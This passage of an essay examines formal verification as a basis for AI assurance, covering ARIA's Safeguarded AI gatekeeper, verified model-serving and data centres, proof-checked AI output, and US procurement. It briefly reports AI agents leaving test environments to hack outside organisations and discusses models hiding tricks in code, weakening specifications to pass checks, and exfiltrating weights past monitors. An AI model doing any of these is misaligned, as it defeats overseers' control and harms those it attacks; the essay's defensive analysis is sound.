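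A critic can therefore argue that this research removes a constraint on deployment, and that its funding buys military capability and only incidentally safety. If better assurance halves the accident rate per vehicle but also persuades commanders to field three times as many vehicles, total accidents rise by half. Many of the harms that worry critics of military AI also aren't accidents, and a weapon that meets its specification may be more dangerous to the people it is aimed at.

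The reply is that armed forces will deploy learned components anyway, especially if they think their rivals are doing so, and that deploying them without assurance is worse. The Pentagon's record on cybersecurity offers some support for this. The Pentagon fielded weapon systems that testers could take over with simple techniques, which suggests that a lack of evidence that a system is secure does not always stop its deployment. The tools also have civilian uses, and DARPA required the program's results to be publicly available.

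The reply is hard to reconcile with DARPA's own account of why the research matters. If a lack of assurance holds back deployment, supplying assurance will speed deployment. If armed forces would deploy regardless, assurance makes their systems safer, but DARPA can't claim to have removed a major obstacle. Each description probably fits some systems. An unmanned aircraft that shares an airfield with people needs approval, so better evidence that it is safe could bring it into service sooner. Commanders may send a cheap drone into combat with little such evidence, and better tools will make that drone safer only if someone insists on using them.

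The objection is therefore weaker when an authority has the power to refuse approval and uses the tools to decide. In the ACAS Xu results, 47 of the 186 checks found a network breaking its requirement, and an authority could refuse approval based on such a finding. Assured Autonomy funded methods that can produce these findings, but as a research program it could not require anyone to act on them.

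## Safeguarded AI and what could be proved about frontier systems

Britain has funded research on AI guarantees through a civilian agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which launched its Safeguarded AI program in 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million. The program's founding director, David Dalrymple, wanted powerful AI systems to come with a mathematical proof that they would rarely cause harm. In late 2025 ARIA canceled the part of the program that would have developed the machine learning for this. The program now prioritizes cybersecurity and pays teams to use AI to prove ordinary software correct.

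Proving AI safe can mean proving that the computers running a model work correctly, that a program or plan the model wrote is correct, or that the model itself behaves well. Each claim needs its own specification, and by 2026 researchers had made far more progress on some than on others.

### The gatekeeper

AI companies mostly test a model by asking it questions, and release it if unsafe answers are rare enough. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objects that a bad answer reveals a problem, but a lack of bad answers says very little about questions nobody asked. Users can also write programs that call the model over and over, which creates situations no tester has tried. He wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold across a whole family of starting conditions, and proposed to get it with a "gatekeeper":

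1. Experts and AI assistants write a world model, a mathematical description of whatever the system will act on, such as a power grid. People audit it, because everything else depends on it.
2. They write a safety specification, which limits the probability of some defined harm in that world model.
3. Developers adapt a frontier model into a controller for the task and adjust it so that it is easier to verify.
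4. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. A small proof checker, itself formally verified, examines the proof, and only a controller that passes goes into use.

Dalrymple and co-authors made the general case for world models, specifications and verifiers in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also published in 2024.

The program's thesis includes a sample specification. In words, it requires that

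P(someone is harmed with the AI in control who would not have been harmed if it did nothing) < 0.0001

Suppose an AI controls the batteries on a power grid, and the only harm that counts is a power failure at one hospital. The world model produces a million equally likely days:

| If the AI does nothing | With the AI in control | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Power stays on | Power stays on | 999,580 |
| Power fails | Power stays on | 170 |
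| Power stays on | Power fails | 120 |
| Power fails | Power fails | 130 |

The AI causes a failure on 120 days in a million that would otherwise have been fine, a probability of 0.00012, so the gatekeeper rejects it. But the AI also reduces total failures from 300 to 250, so it would pass a specification that limited the total to 275. No one can settle mathematically whether avoiding new harm matters more than reducing harm overall. ARIA has funded social scientists to study how the people affected could take part in such choices.

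Dalrymple also made a strategic argument, modeling rival AI developers as players in a game who each decide whether to use their most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers. In his model, they could agree to this restriction if the restricted systems made the world safe from rogue AI within about 15 years and, in the meantime, earned more than 5 percent of what unrestricted AI would earn.

### Why ARIA changed course

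The canceled award would have given £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the award was meant to produce, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed.

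His successor, Nora Ammann, published a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It says the £18 million went to tools instead, including a common mathematical language for models and specifications, a database that accepts theorems only with valid proofs, and ways for people to audit what fleets of AI agents produce. Ammann writes that the program also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity.

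ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. Each team must build production-ready, security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties under a stated threat model. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a red team attacks every system. The plan resembles HACMS, except that AI does much of the proving, and ARIA acknowledges the influence. ARIA also hired Kathleen Fisher, who had managed HACMS, as its chief executive.

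ARIA's requirements are clearer than the Pentagon's were for Autodin II, and someone other than the supplier attacks the resulting software. But ARIA will not buy the software. It asks applicants for a credible route to adoption, which is roughly what DARPA hoped for too. The program ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists how its open-source tools will be maintained after that as one of the open questions.

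Better commercial models were a good reason not to train a special AI to write proofs. They are a weaker reason to expect powerful controllers that are easy to verify, because a model can get better at proving theorems without becoming easier to verify itself. Ammann still wants to certify AI control of physical systems, but as a later step.

### Proofs about the computers that run a model

A language model generates text one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, points out that the software for running one has an unusually clean specification, since the model's calculation for each token is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. The software itself is complicated because it has to be fast. It reuses stored results when several requests begin with the same text, and it processes many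 customers' requests together on one graphics processor (GPU). A proof would show that these shortcuts don't change the results. For two customers, A and B, and with any random choices held fixed, one useful property is:

A's answer when the server handles A and B together = A's answer when the server handles A alone

A server with this property cannot leak B's text to A through A's answers.

Rounding complicates even this. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A server that groups requests differently may add the same numbers in a different order. The specification must either fix the order, which can slow the server down, or allow a small error. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a small error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

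Donaldson works at Imperial College London, which has started a project called Keystone with the Swiss university EPFL to build verified software for running language models. ARIA's cybersecurity call is funding it. Keystone can build on existing work such as seL4, CompCert and Donaldson's earlier tool GPUVerify, which looks for proofs that the thousands of threads in a GPU program never interfere with one another's data. But the project is new, and a proof about the serving software would still have to assume that the GPU's driver and circuits work.

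Training software could also have a specification, such as that the final weights result from running a stated procedure on stated data. A proof of this would help rule out tampering during training, but it would not show that the data was good or what the model had learned from it.

According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a 2026 report by RAND, an American research institute, examines whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure" the infrastructure on which AI runs. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a data center designed to protect models from theft by the most capable foreign governments. The design divides the data center into strictly separate parts, connects them through hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and uses formally verified protocols wherever information has to cross between them.

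A data center like this still has to send out answers. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, and a verified link out of the building carries at most 100 kilobytes a second. An attacker who had taken over the server could disguise the weights as answers, but sending them all would take about 116 days even at the link's full capacity. The proof would give the guards time to notice the theft but would not make it impossible.

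RAND says that such centers can be built now with proven technologies. It concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most purposes, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software suits verification because nobody has to keep revising the proofs, but AI companies change their software all the time. Digital's VAX kernel was similarly limited, because it lacked Ethernet support when it reached customers. The centers' customers may be more willing to accept such limits, since some of them would otherwise be unable to use the most sensitive models at all.

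Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that in 2026 AI agents left their test environments and hacked outside organizations. Verified isolation would address only some of the causes, because it enforces whatever access people have configured, including access they granted by mistake.

### Proofs about what a model produces

A buyer who can check a program's proof doesn't need to trust the model that wrote the program, even if the model is trying to do harm. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that a proof can block attacks nobody has anticipated, provided people manage to write the right specification.

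Suppose an AI writes a backup program, and a proof shows that the program never changes a file outside one folder. The program then can't corrupt the rest of the disk, even if the AI hid a trick in the code. It could still send the folder's contents to a stranger, unless the specification also forbids that. A reviewer therefore still has to think of everything worth protecting, though no longer of every trick the AI might try.

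Mathematics is the easiest case because the theorem is what the customer wants. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with machine-checkable proofs that anyone can download and verify in minutes. Software is harder because someone must first turn a need into a specification. The verified zlib shows that AI agents can already produce a useful program with a proof, but its faulty archive reader shows that parts nobody specified can still contain errors.

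Plans and designs usually need a world model as well. Suppose an AI schedules a year of maintenance for power stations. One requirement might be that, in every hour,

capacity still running ≥ forecast demand + reserve

A short program can check all 8,760 hours of the schedule, however the AI found it. But the check depends on the forecast, so a cold spell that nobody predicted could cause a shortage even though every hour passed. Ammann means this kind of guarantee when she describes planning tools whose recommendations are certified "relative to a formal model".

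AI companies might also use proof checkers during training. Dalrymple thinks a checker would be much harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is right as long as the model can't write or change the specification and the checker has no bugs like those found in Lean. A model that helps write the specification could make its own task easier by weakening the requirements, perhaps without anyone noticing. Donaldson therefore advises people to review and test specifications especially carefully when an AI writes the proofs.

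The buyer also has to know that the proof applies to the program actually running. Ammann treats this as an open problem when one organization gives a proof to another, particularly if the supplier wants to keep its code secret.

### Proofs about the model itself

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens each. That number alone doesn't rule out a proof, since the proof about binary search also covered far more cases than anyone could test. The bigger problem is what to prove. One would like to show that

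for every prompt x, the model's answer to x is harmless

but nobody has a definition of "harmless" that a machine could apply. The same chemistry answer may help a student or a poisoner, and several harmless answers can add up to a dangerous one.

Singh and Chawla argue in *Position* that formal methods are the right foundation for safe AI because testing and benchmarks can't show when or why a model will fail. That criticism of testing is fair, but verification still needs a specification, which is missing. Galois, whose business is formal methods, has written that the vast majority of machine-learning models "simply do not lend themselves to formal verification." Researchers can prove narrow properties of small networks like ACAS Xu's, but language models are far beyond their tools.

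A more practical approach is to put a verified boundary around the model. This was the theme of an American workshop in August 2026. Its discussion paper, Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026), says that modern AI is nondeterministic and that formal methods, being deterministic, could provide guaranteed boundaries for it. But a language model gives the same answer to a prompt every time if its random choices and the order of its arithmetic are fixed, and people still can't specify what that answer should be, so nondeterminism isn't really the main obstacle.

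An AI agent could pay a company's bills through a small verified program that refuses any payment above £500 and stops when the day's total reaches £2,000. These limits would hold whatever the agent did, even if a criminal took it over. But the criminal could still collect £2,000 a day by submitting four fake £500 bills. Tighter limits would reduce the loss but make the agent less useful.

### Is proof now cheap?

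Until recently, cost was the most common objection to formal verification. seL4 was already expensive to verify, and Donaldson reports that re-verifying the kernel after its developers added a single feature took about a person-year. Donaldson also cites a study of seL4 and other large projects, which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If that holds, cutting the cost of each line of proof by a factor of a hundred would let the same budget cover statements only ten times as long.

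HighVoltage, which RAND conceived and funded, is the clearest attempt to measure the effect of AI. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the target as about 1,200 lines of code from WireGuard, a program for encrypted connections that is part of the Linux kernel. The code handles the handshake, in which two computers confirm each other's identity and agree on keys. Galois is using AI with established tools for verifying C, and a company called Math, Inc. is attempting the same proof in Lean.

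At seL4's rate of about a quarter of a day per line, verifying 1,200 lines would take 300 working days, or more than 500 including work on proof tools. At $220 to $400 a line, the 1,200 lines would cost $264,000 to $480,000. HighVoltage's goal is to finish in days or weeks. As of late August 2026, Galois had still not reported on its project page either a finished proof or an explanation of what had gone wrong.

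Galois says either result would be a win, because a failure would show researchers what to fix. That makes sense for a research project, but a failure would not be a win for a customer who needed a verified WireGuard. Even if the project succeeded, the handshake would still run inside an unverified Linux kernel, where an error elsewhere could overwrite its memory. To judge the cost, outsiders would also need to know how many hours the experts spent, which is known for LOCK.

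Other results from 2026 are encouraging. Donaldson says the best models of late 2025 were a step change, and with AI he quickly produced a sizable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person used many AI agents to take on a verified stack, the kind of work that used to occupy expert teams for years. It also mentions a 986,000-line AI-generated library of economics proofs. The paper concludes that AI can produce verified mathematics, and that the remaining questions are what it costs, who can afford it and how to keep it reliable.

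These are still reports from enthusiasts. *AI with Authority* is by a formal-methods specialist, who doesn't claim that other people would get the same results. Donaldson is also an experienced researcher, and he notes that the benefits depend on access to the best models and a lot of computing power.

The size of ARIA's grants is also a reason for caution, because ARIA isn't yet paying as if proof were cheap. If a person-year costs £150,000, a grant of £2.5 million to £3.5 million pays for 17 to 23 person-years. seL4 took 22, including the code and the proof tools. The grants also have to cover computing and preparing software for real users, though, and the teams may produce much more than seL4's developers did.

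There is also a limit to how much cheaper proofs can help. Suppose that a share *a* of a project's cost goes on specifications and human review, and AI makes the rest *k* times cheaper. Then

new cost / old cost = a + (1 − a)/k

If *a* is 20 percent and *k* is 100, the project costs about a fifth of what it did before. Even if the proofs were free, the cost would hardly fall further. The remaining work also requires people who understand the system well. Donaldson suspects that AI will leave fewer people with deep expertise, because people learn by getting stuck and an AI will always be there to help. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting applications to the program, Ammann agrees that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard."

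AI may help most with maintenance. Donaldson reports that the engineers of Amazon's verified authorization program had trouble with proofs that broke after small, unrelated edits, and that the problem got worse as the code grew and eventually delayed releases. Agents that repair such proofs overnight would remove one of the main reasons to abandon a verified program. Donaldson is less hopeful about fully automatic verification, since a language model can't reduce the number of states a system can be in.

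Proofs also become more valuable if AI makes attacks easier, because unfixed flaws are then more dangerous. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a response to philanthropies wondering what to fund in this area, points out that some industries can't patch quickly. Medical device makers, for example, face rules on software updates, so a proof before the device ships is worth more to them than to a website operator who can fix a bug the same day. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* adds that the threat of an escaped superintelligent AI could justify protecting a power grid more heavily than the threat of any human attacker would.

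AI has therefore probably changed the economics for small, new programs with clear specifications. There is much less evidence that it has done so for the large, old programs that most of the world depends on, and HighVoltage will test only a small piece of one.

### The argument over guaranteed-safe AI

The boldest claims for proof go well beyond software. *Provably safe systems* (2023) claims that provably safe systems could counteract each catastrophic risk on a list that includes bioterrorism, automated warfare and AI that seeks power. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and spread it with drones. The paper says provably safe infrastructure could stop such an attack.

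Critics reply that nobody can specify the harm. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proving a piece of DNA is safe for people would require simulating whole human bodies, with some 36 trillion cells each, for years. A commenter on the essay agrees that this is impossible but calls it a straw man, saying the actual proposal was to check narrower questions about whether someone is using DNA synthesis to make something harmful.

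The narrower version in the commenter's reply is feasible because it gives up much of what *Provably safe systems* promised. Engineers could try to prove that a DNA synthesizer's software never makes a sequence that matches an entry on a list of known dangerous ones. This is an ordinary property of a program, and proving it requires no model of the human body. But the proof wouldn't show that the list is complete, and it would have no effect on a laboratory with a different machine.

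World models are open to a different objection, which is that the real world may depart from the model in ways that matter. If a proof limits the probability of harm within the model to *p*, and the probability of such a departure is *q*, the real probability of harm could be as high as about *p* + *q*. With *p* at 0.0001 and *q* at 0.01, that is about a hundred times the limit proved within the model. To show by testing that *q* is below 0.0001, with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a single departure, which is the kind of testing that proof was supposed to avoid.

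Dalrymple anticipated some of this. He wanted world models that can give a range when the exact value is unknown. If a model gave demand only as between 30 and 50 gigawatts, the proof would have to hold for every value in between. A wider range makes the model more likely to be right but makes the proof harder, and if the range is wide enough, no controller will pass. Ammann's plans add monitors that compare the model with what happens. If a monitor caught 90 percent of departures from the model in time for a safe shutdown, *q* would in effect fall from 0.01 to 0.001, but engineers would have to measure the monitor's success rate because they can't prove it.

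Physical machines can also violate the assumptions of a proof about their software. The owner of a DNA synthesizer can open the case and replace the chip that checks the list. The maker could add a sensor that disables the machine when someone opens it, but would then have to assume that the sensor works and that nobody can bypass it. HACMS made such problems manageable by considering only remote attackers. That assumption would be reasonable for a guarded power station but much less so for equipment in a terrorist's own laboratory.

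Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, considers verification an important part of the portfolio but warns against over-claiming. He is more worried about people who don't use the safe version. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that AI confined to the role of a tool will not stay confined, because someone will turn it into an agent with a trivial loop of code that asks it for the best next action and sends the answer to a robot. Dalrymple's strategic argument addressed this kind of worry by giving developers a reason to keep using gatekeepers. ARIA has since conceded that agreement is unlikely to come in time, and it has no other way to make developers use them.

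The defenders have good replies about particular devices and programs, where someone can write down the property to be proved and control the surroundings, but not about a general-purpose model that talks to millions of people. Even ARIA's more modest plan depends partly on AI that behaves well. Ammann writes that her program assumes AI agents can speed up formal methods without being trusted blindly, but that how much they help will depend on how aligned and reliable they are. The program is therefore still watching whether frontier models are likely to remain "reasonably steerable through 2030."

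## Government purchasing as a source of demand for verifiable AI

ARIA and DARPA pay people to produce verified software, but neither agency promises to buy it. Other parts of the US government could make that promise. The leading American AI developers already sell to federal agencies and want to sell more, so officials can set conditions on frontier AI through contracts, without a new law. Agencies have already done this for political bias in AI models. They could do the same for verifiability, although it is less certain that developers would change their products for federal business.

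### How a preference becomes a requirement

An agency can make a property a pass/fail condition for bidders, or it can give the property some weight when it scores bids. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that a scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because suppliers adapt to it before anyone announces a mandate. The scoring advantage can later become a pass/fail condition.

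A small example shows what a scoring advantage is worth. Suppose an agency awards up to 60 points for technical quality, 30 for price and 10 for a machine-checked proof. The cheapest bidder gets all 30 price points, and a bidder asking *p* million dollars gets 30 times the lowest price divided by *p*. Two bidders have equal technical scores. One asks $38 million and offers no proof. The other offers a proof, and the two tie when

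10 + 30 × 38/*p* = 30

This gives *p* = 57, so the agency has in effect offered up to $19 million for the proof. If the agency had instead required a proof as a floor, the bidder without one could not have competed, and the other bidder could have charged as much as the agency could pay. A scoring advantage is therefore safer than a floor while few suppliers can meet the condition.

Federal contract terms can also reach AI developers that have not signed a federal contract, because a contractor may build its service on a model it rents from a developer. The Department of Energy's 2026 contract clause on "unbiased AI" applies to subcontractors at every tier, and the department can terminate a contract for noncompliance. Even without such a clause, a contractor can face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, if its certifications turn out to be false because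 of a supplier. It therefore has good reason to demand matching commitments from its suppliers.

Tillipman's most encouraging precedent is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products conformed, and other large buyers began asking for the same documents. Vendors then found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product than to maintain a separate federal version.

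Congress created that rule, but requirements can also start in the executive branch. FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, began as guidance from the White House budget office. It quickly became, in practice, a condition for selling cloud services to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into law. CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive information and now applies through a contract clause. Contractors' objections narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years.

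Like the 2021 order on secure development, these programs mostly spread practices that some suppliers already followed, so they are weak evidence that suppliers could meet a demand for proofs.

### The June 2026 order and what followed

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

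The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials can choose those partners together. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license.

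An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

Ten days after the signing, the government used a compulsory power anyway. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ending public access to them. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limit. By July 8, the administration had approved a broad release.

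The center, a liberal advocacy group, considers this a de facto licensing system. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals "almost vibes-based." Both have political reasons to criticize the administration, but OpenAI's announcement confirms the government's request. However, the pressure came from export law and direct requests rather than contract terms, so these events are weak evidence of how much influence government purchasing has.

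The White House announced that the framework had met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for it to be published. By then, Stan (2026) had reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read it and that officials had largely left out open-source developers. It was still unpublished in mid-October, so suppliers who hadn't seen it couldn't prepare for its requirements. Conner (2026) noted that month in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside could tell which models it covered.

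In late September, Trump and six companies signed another voluntary agreement, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signers met administration officials on December 3 and agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. One purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways."

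That phrase could become a specification if someone listed the expected ways. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that the companies stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing the controls. Until those standards exist, each auditor will have to decide what counts as compliance. The parties to Autodin II went to court over a similar gap.

Congress came closer to a purchasing rule in Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it adopts. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that these standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. The officials who write them could allow proofs as evidence, as DO-333 does.

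The 2027 act may add to this, but Congress had not finished it by late November. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. Republicans then lost both chambers in the midterms, and Democrats were due to take over in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned that the act faced an "uncertain and politically complicated future." Committee leaders were still negotiating a final text after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties pushed for tighter controls on chip exports in the late debate over AI.

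### Testing for danger and asking for proof

Under the June order, officials test whether a model is good enough at hacking to be dangerous. This differs from asking what anyone can prove about a service that uses the model. The two claims have different forms:

- Dangerous capability: for at least one attack on a list, the model succeeds.
- Verifiable property: for every input, the service never takes a stated forbidden action.

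Testing can establish the first claim, because one success is enough, but the second needs a proof. The answers are also independent, since a covered frontier model could run behind a verified boundary and a model too weak to be covered could run on an insecure server.

The two demands also reward different things. Tillipman calls the designation a risk label, not a seal of approval. Yet in the same order, Trump told officials to help agencies and critical infrastructure operators obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A developer might therefore win customers because its model is better at hacking. Such testing may still protect the public, but demand that rewards capability isn't safety-directed.

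Tests and proofs also differ in how much secrecy they need. A developer that knew the hacking tasks in advance could train its model to do well or badly on them, so Tillipman accepts that the tests should stay confidential. She objects to hiding the standard and to leaving suppliers no way to challenge a designation. The specification for a proof can be public, because a supplier that has studied it must still satisfy it to pass.

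Jake Taylor, who helped set up the government's AI testing center, argues in Tech Policy Press that agencies should base AI purchases on documented checks. Each delivered system would come with a record of which constraints were checked, by what method and with how much uncertainty. He would start with trial purchases in a few programs. As a precedent, he cites FIPS 140, a federal scheme that has validated encryption modules since 1995, and credits it with building the market for trustworthy modules.

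Taylor now runs Axiomatic AI, which might sell to such a market, so he has a stake in the proposal. Encryption is also an unusually favorable case, because its algorithms have short, exact specifications that every customer can share. An agency buying an AI service would have to write much of the specification itself to fit its own work.

### An illustrative requirement for an AI service

Suppose the Army wants an AI service that writes small programs for its logistics system and plans truck deliveries. The model runs on the supplier's ordinary graphics processors, and the Army treats it as untrusted. The contract could include these clauses:

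1. The model's tools, and any programs it writes, run in partitions that can communicate only through the channels listed in an annex. The supplier provides a proof that the separating software enforces the list on the processor and version in use.
2. For every program that the Army marks as critical, the supplier delivers a machine-checked proof that the code has no memory errors or overflows and meets a specification the Army has approved. The model has no permission to change the specification.
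3. A separate monitor checks every booking the model makes before it takes effect, and refuses any that exceeds the Army's limits. The supplier provides a proof that no sequence of requests can get past the monitor.

The first clause's wording about the processor comes from experience with the Little Bird, whose version of seL4 almost certainly lacked a complete proof. The table shows what the Army would receive under each clause, who could check it and who would probably pay for it.

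| Clause | Evidence | Checker | Likely cost-bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Proof, list of channels and list of assumptions | An independent laboratory reruns the proof, and a red team attacks the running system | The government for the first version, through research funding; then the supplier, which can spread the upkeep over all its customers |
| Proofs with code | Specification, code and proof for each release | The Army reruns every proof automatically, and reviewers from outside the supplier examine the specifications | The supplier for finding proofs; the Army for writing and reviewing specifications |
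| Limits on actions | Proof about the monitor and a log of refused bookings | The laboratory checks the proof, and Army staff review the log | The Army, because the limits apply only to its own work |

The monitor looks simple, but it is easy to get wrong. Say the model may book at most 20 trucks a day and has already booked 15. Two requests for four trucks each arrive at the same moment. The monitor compares both with the current total, finds that 15 + 4 = 19 is within the limit, and approves them. The total is then 23. Testers who send one request at a time will never see this happen. The proof has to show that

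if booked ≤ 20 before a step, then booked ≤ 20 after it

for every order in which the steps can occur. It will fail until the programmer combines checking and booking into a single step that nothing can interrupt.

A monitor like this is a small program, so the Army could reasonably expect several bidders to be able to verify one and could make the third clause a minimum requirement from the start. Far fewer suppliers could offer verified isolation today, so the Army could begin by giving extra points to bids that include it, then require it once several companies have delivered it. The clause on code corresponds roughly to L4 on the Pentagon's five-level scale, and its success depends on whether Army staff can tell a useful specification from a weak one.

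The Army should also ask for a separate price for updating the proofs for each release. Even with every clause in force, the model could send 20 trucks to the wrong depot unless the limits also cover destinations.

### What a $200 million contract is worth

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with four leading American AI developers, including Anthropic. The law firm Mintz (2025) gives the ceiling for each as $200 million. In May 2026 Anthropic stated that its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year. The contract's share is therefore

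$200 million / $47 billion ≈ 0.4 percent

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the contract's $200 million ceiling falls to 0.3 percent of annual revenue. Even that overstates the Pentagon's share, because the ceiling is the most it could spend over the life of the contract, not in a single year. The Pentagon has also tried to stop using Anthropic's products, so its actual spending may be close to nothing.

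If a federal condition made Anthropic's products slightly less attractive to other customers and reduced its revenue by 1 percent, the company would lose $650 million a year, more than three times the contract's ceiling. No company would accept that for the contract alone. But a condition that costs $5 million to meet and leaves the commercial product unchanged could pay for itself. The government's leverage depends at least as much on the cost of the condition as on the share of the supplier's revenue that comes from the government.

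The Pentagon could become a much larger infrastructure customer. Its 2027 budget request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is 230 times the ceiling of one of the 2025 awards. The Pentagon could require verified isolation in its own data centers without asking a developer to change its commercial service. But the administration put the money in a $350 billion package that Republicans hoped to pass without Democratic votes, and Defense Daily reported in late November that the package was unlikely to become law.

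A small buyer can matter if its requirement ends up in the supplier's standard product. This happened with accessibility requirements and the Orange Book's C2 features, but not with A1. A verified monitor is closer to C2 because banks and hospitals also want limits on what an AI agent can do, and the supplier could sell them the same monitor with different limits.

Buyers who can't judge the evidence themselves can also use a federal credential. Few agencies have the staff to assess a frontier model. In March 2026, according to Tillipman, the government's AI testing center agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a central platform where agencies try out and adopt AI. If the center checked proofs once, a hospital or a state government could also rely on the result. But buyers learned little about security from Common Criteria certificates, so a credential helps only if it states exactly what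 was proved.

Public money also achieves much more when it pays for verification tools. $200 million is about 11 times what DARPA gave the air-vehicle team in HACMS. One percent of the four awards' combined ceiling, or $8 million, would pay for 40 person-years at $200,000 each, almost twice the 22 that went into seL4's code, proof and proof tools. AI companies have little reason to fund proof checkers that their customers can run or reviewers who work for the buyer, so a modest federal budget for these could make a noticeable difference.

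### Objections to relying on defense buyers

Suppliers may refuse the terms, though Tillipman thinks contractors rarely give up government business and usually fight over the details instead. Reactions to the June order support this, since OpenAI promised within days to comply and Anthropic praised the order. But sharing a model for 30 days is a much smaller commitment than redesigning a product.

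A supplier is more likely to accept the contract and build a separate federal version, which could fall behind the commercial one, as Digital's kernel fell behind newer computers. The Army's clauses reduce this risk because they mostly apply to software around the model, so the supplier could replace the model without repeating the proofs about the partitions and the monitor. A defense contractor could also build those parts around a rented model, so the Army would not depend on the developer's cooperation.

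Agencies could waive the clauses, as they waived the Orange Book's requirements, though machine-checked proofs would at least remove slow evaluation as an excuse. Agencies could be required to publish each waiver, with an expiry date and the name of the official who granted it. This wouldn't stop a commander who urgently needs a system from getting a waiver, but Congress could see how often waivers were granted, whereas outsiders can't count the exceptions made under a classified framework.

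The objection that defense buyers may want fewer restrictions on AI is harder to answer. When Anthropic insisted on limits on how the government could use its models, the Pentagon objected and labeled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove Anthropic from all military work, although the NSA and other parts of the government continued to work with it. Anthropic sued, and by late June a court had temporarily blocked the label and a government-wide ban.

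The dispute was over who decides how a model may be used. A customer that rejects its supplier's limits may still want proof that a system obeys the customer's own limits. No commander wants the enemy to take over a planning service, so the Army's clauses fit military interests fairly well where they protect the Army. They offer much less to anyone else because the Army writes the limits, and it could obtain a flawless proof that a weapon follows orders without requiring any protection for civilians.

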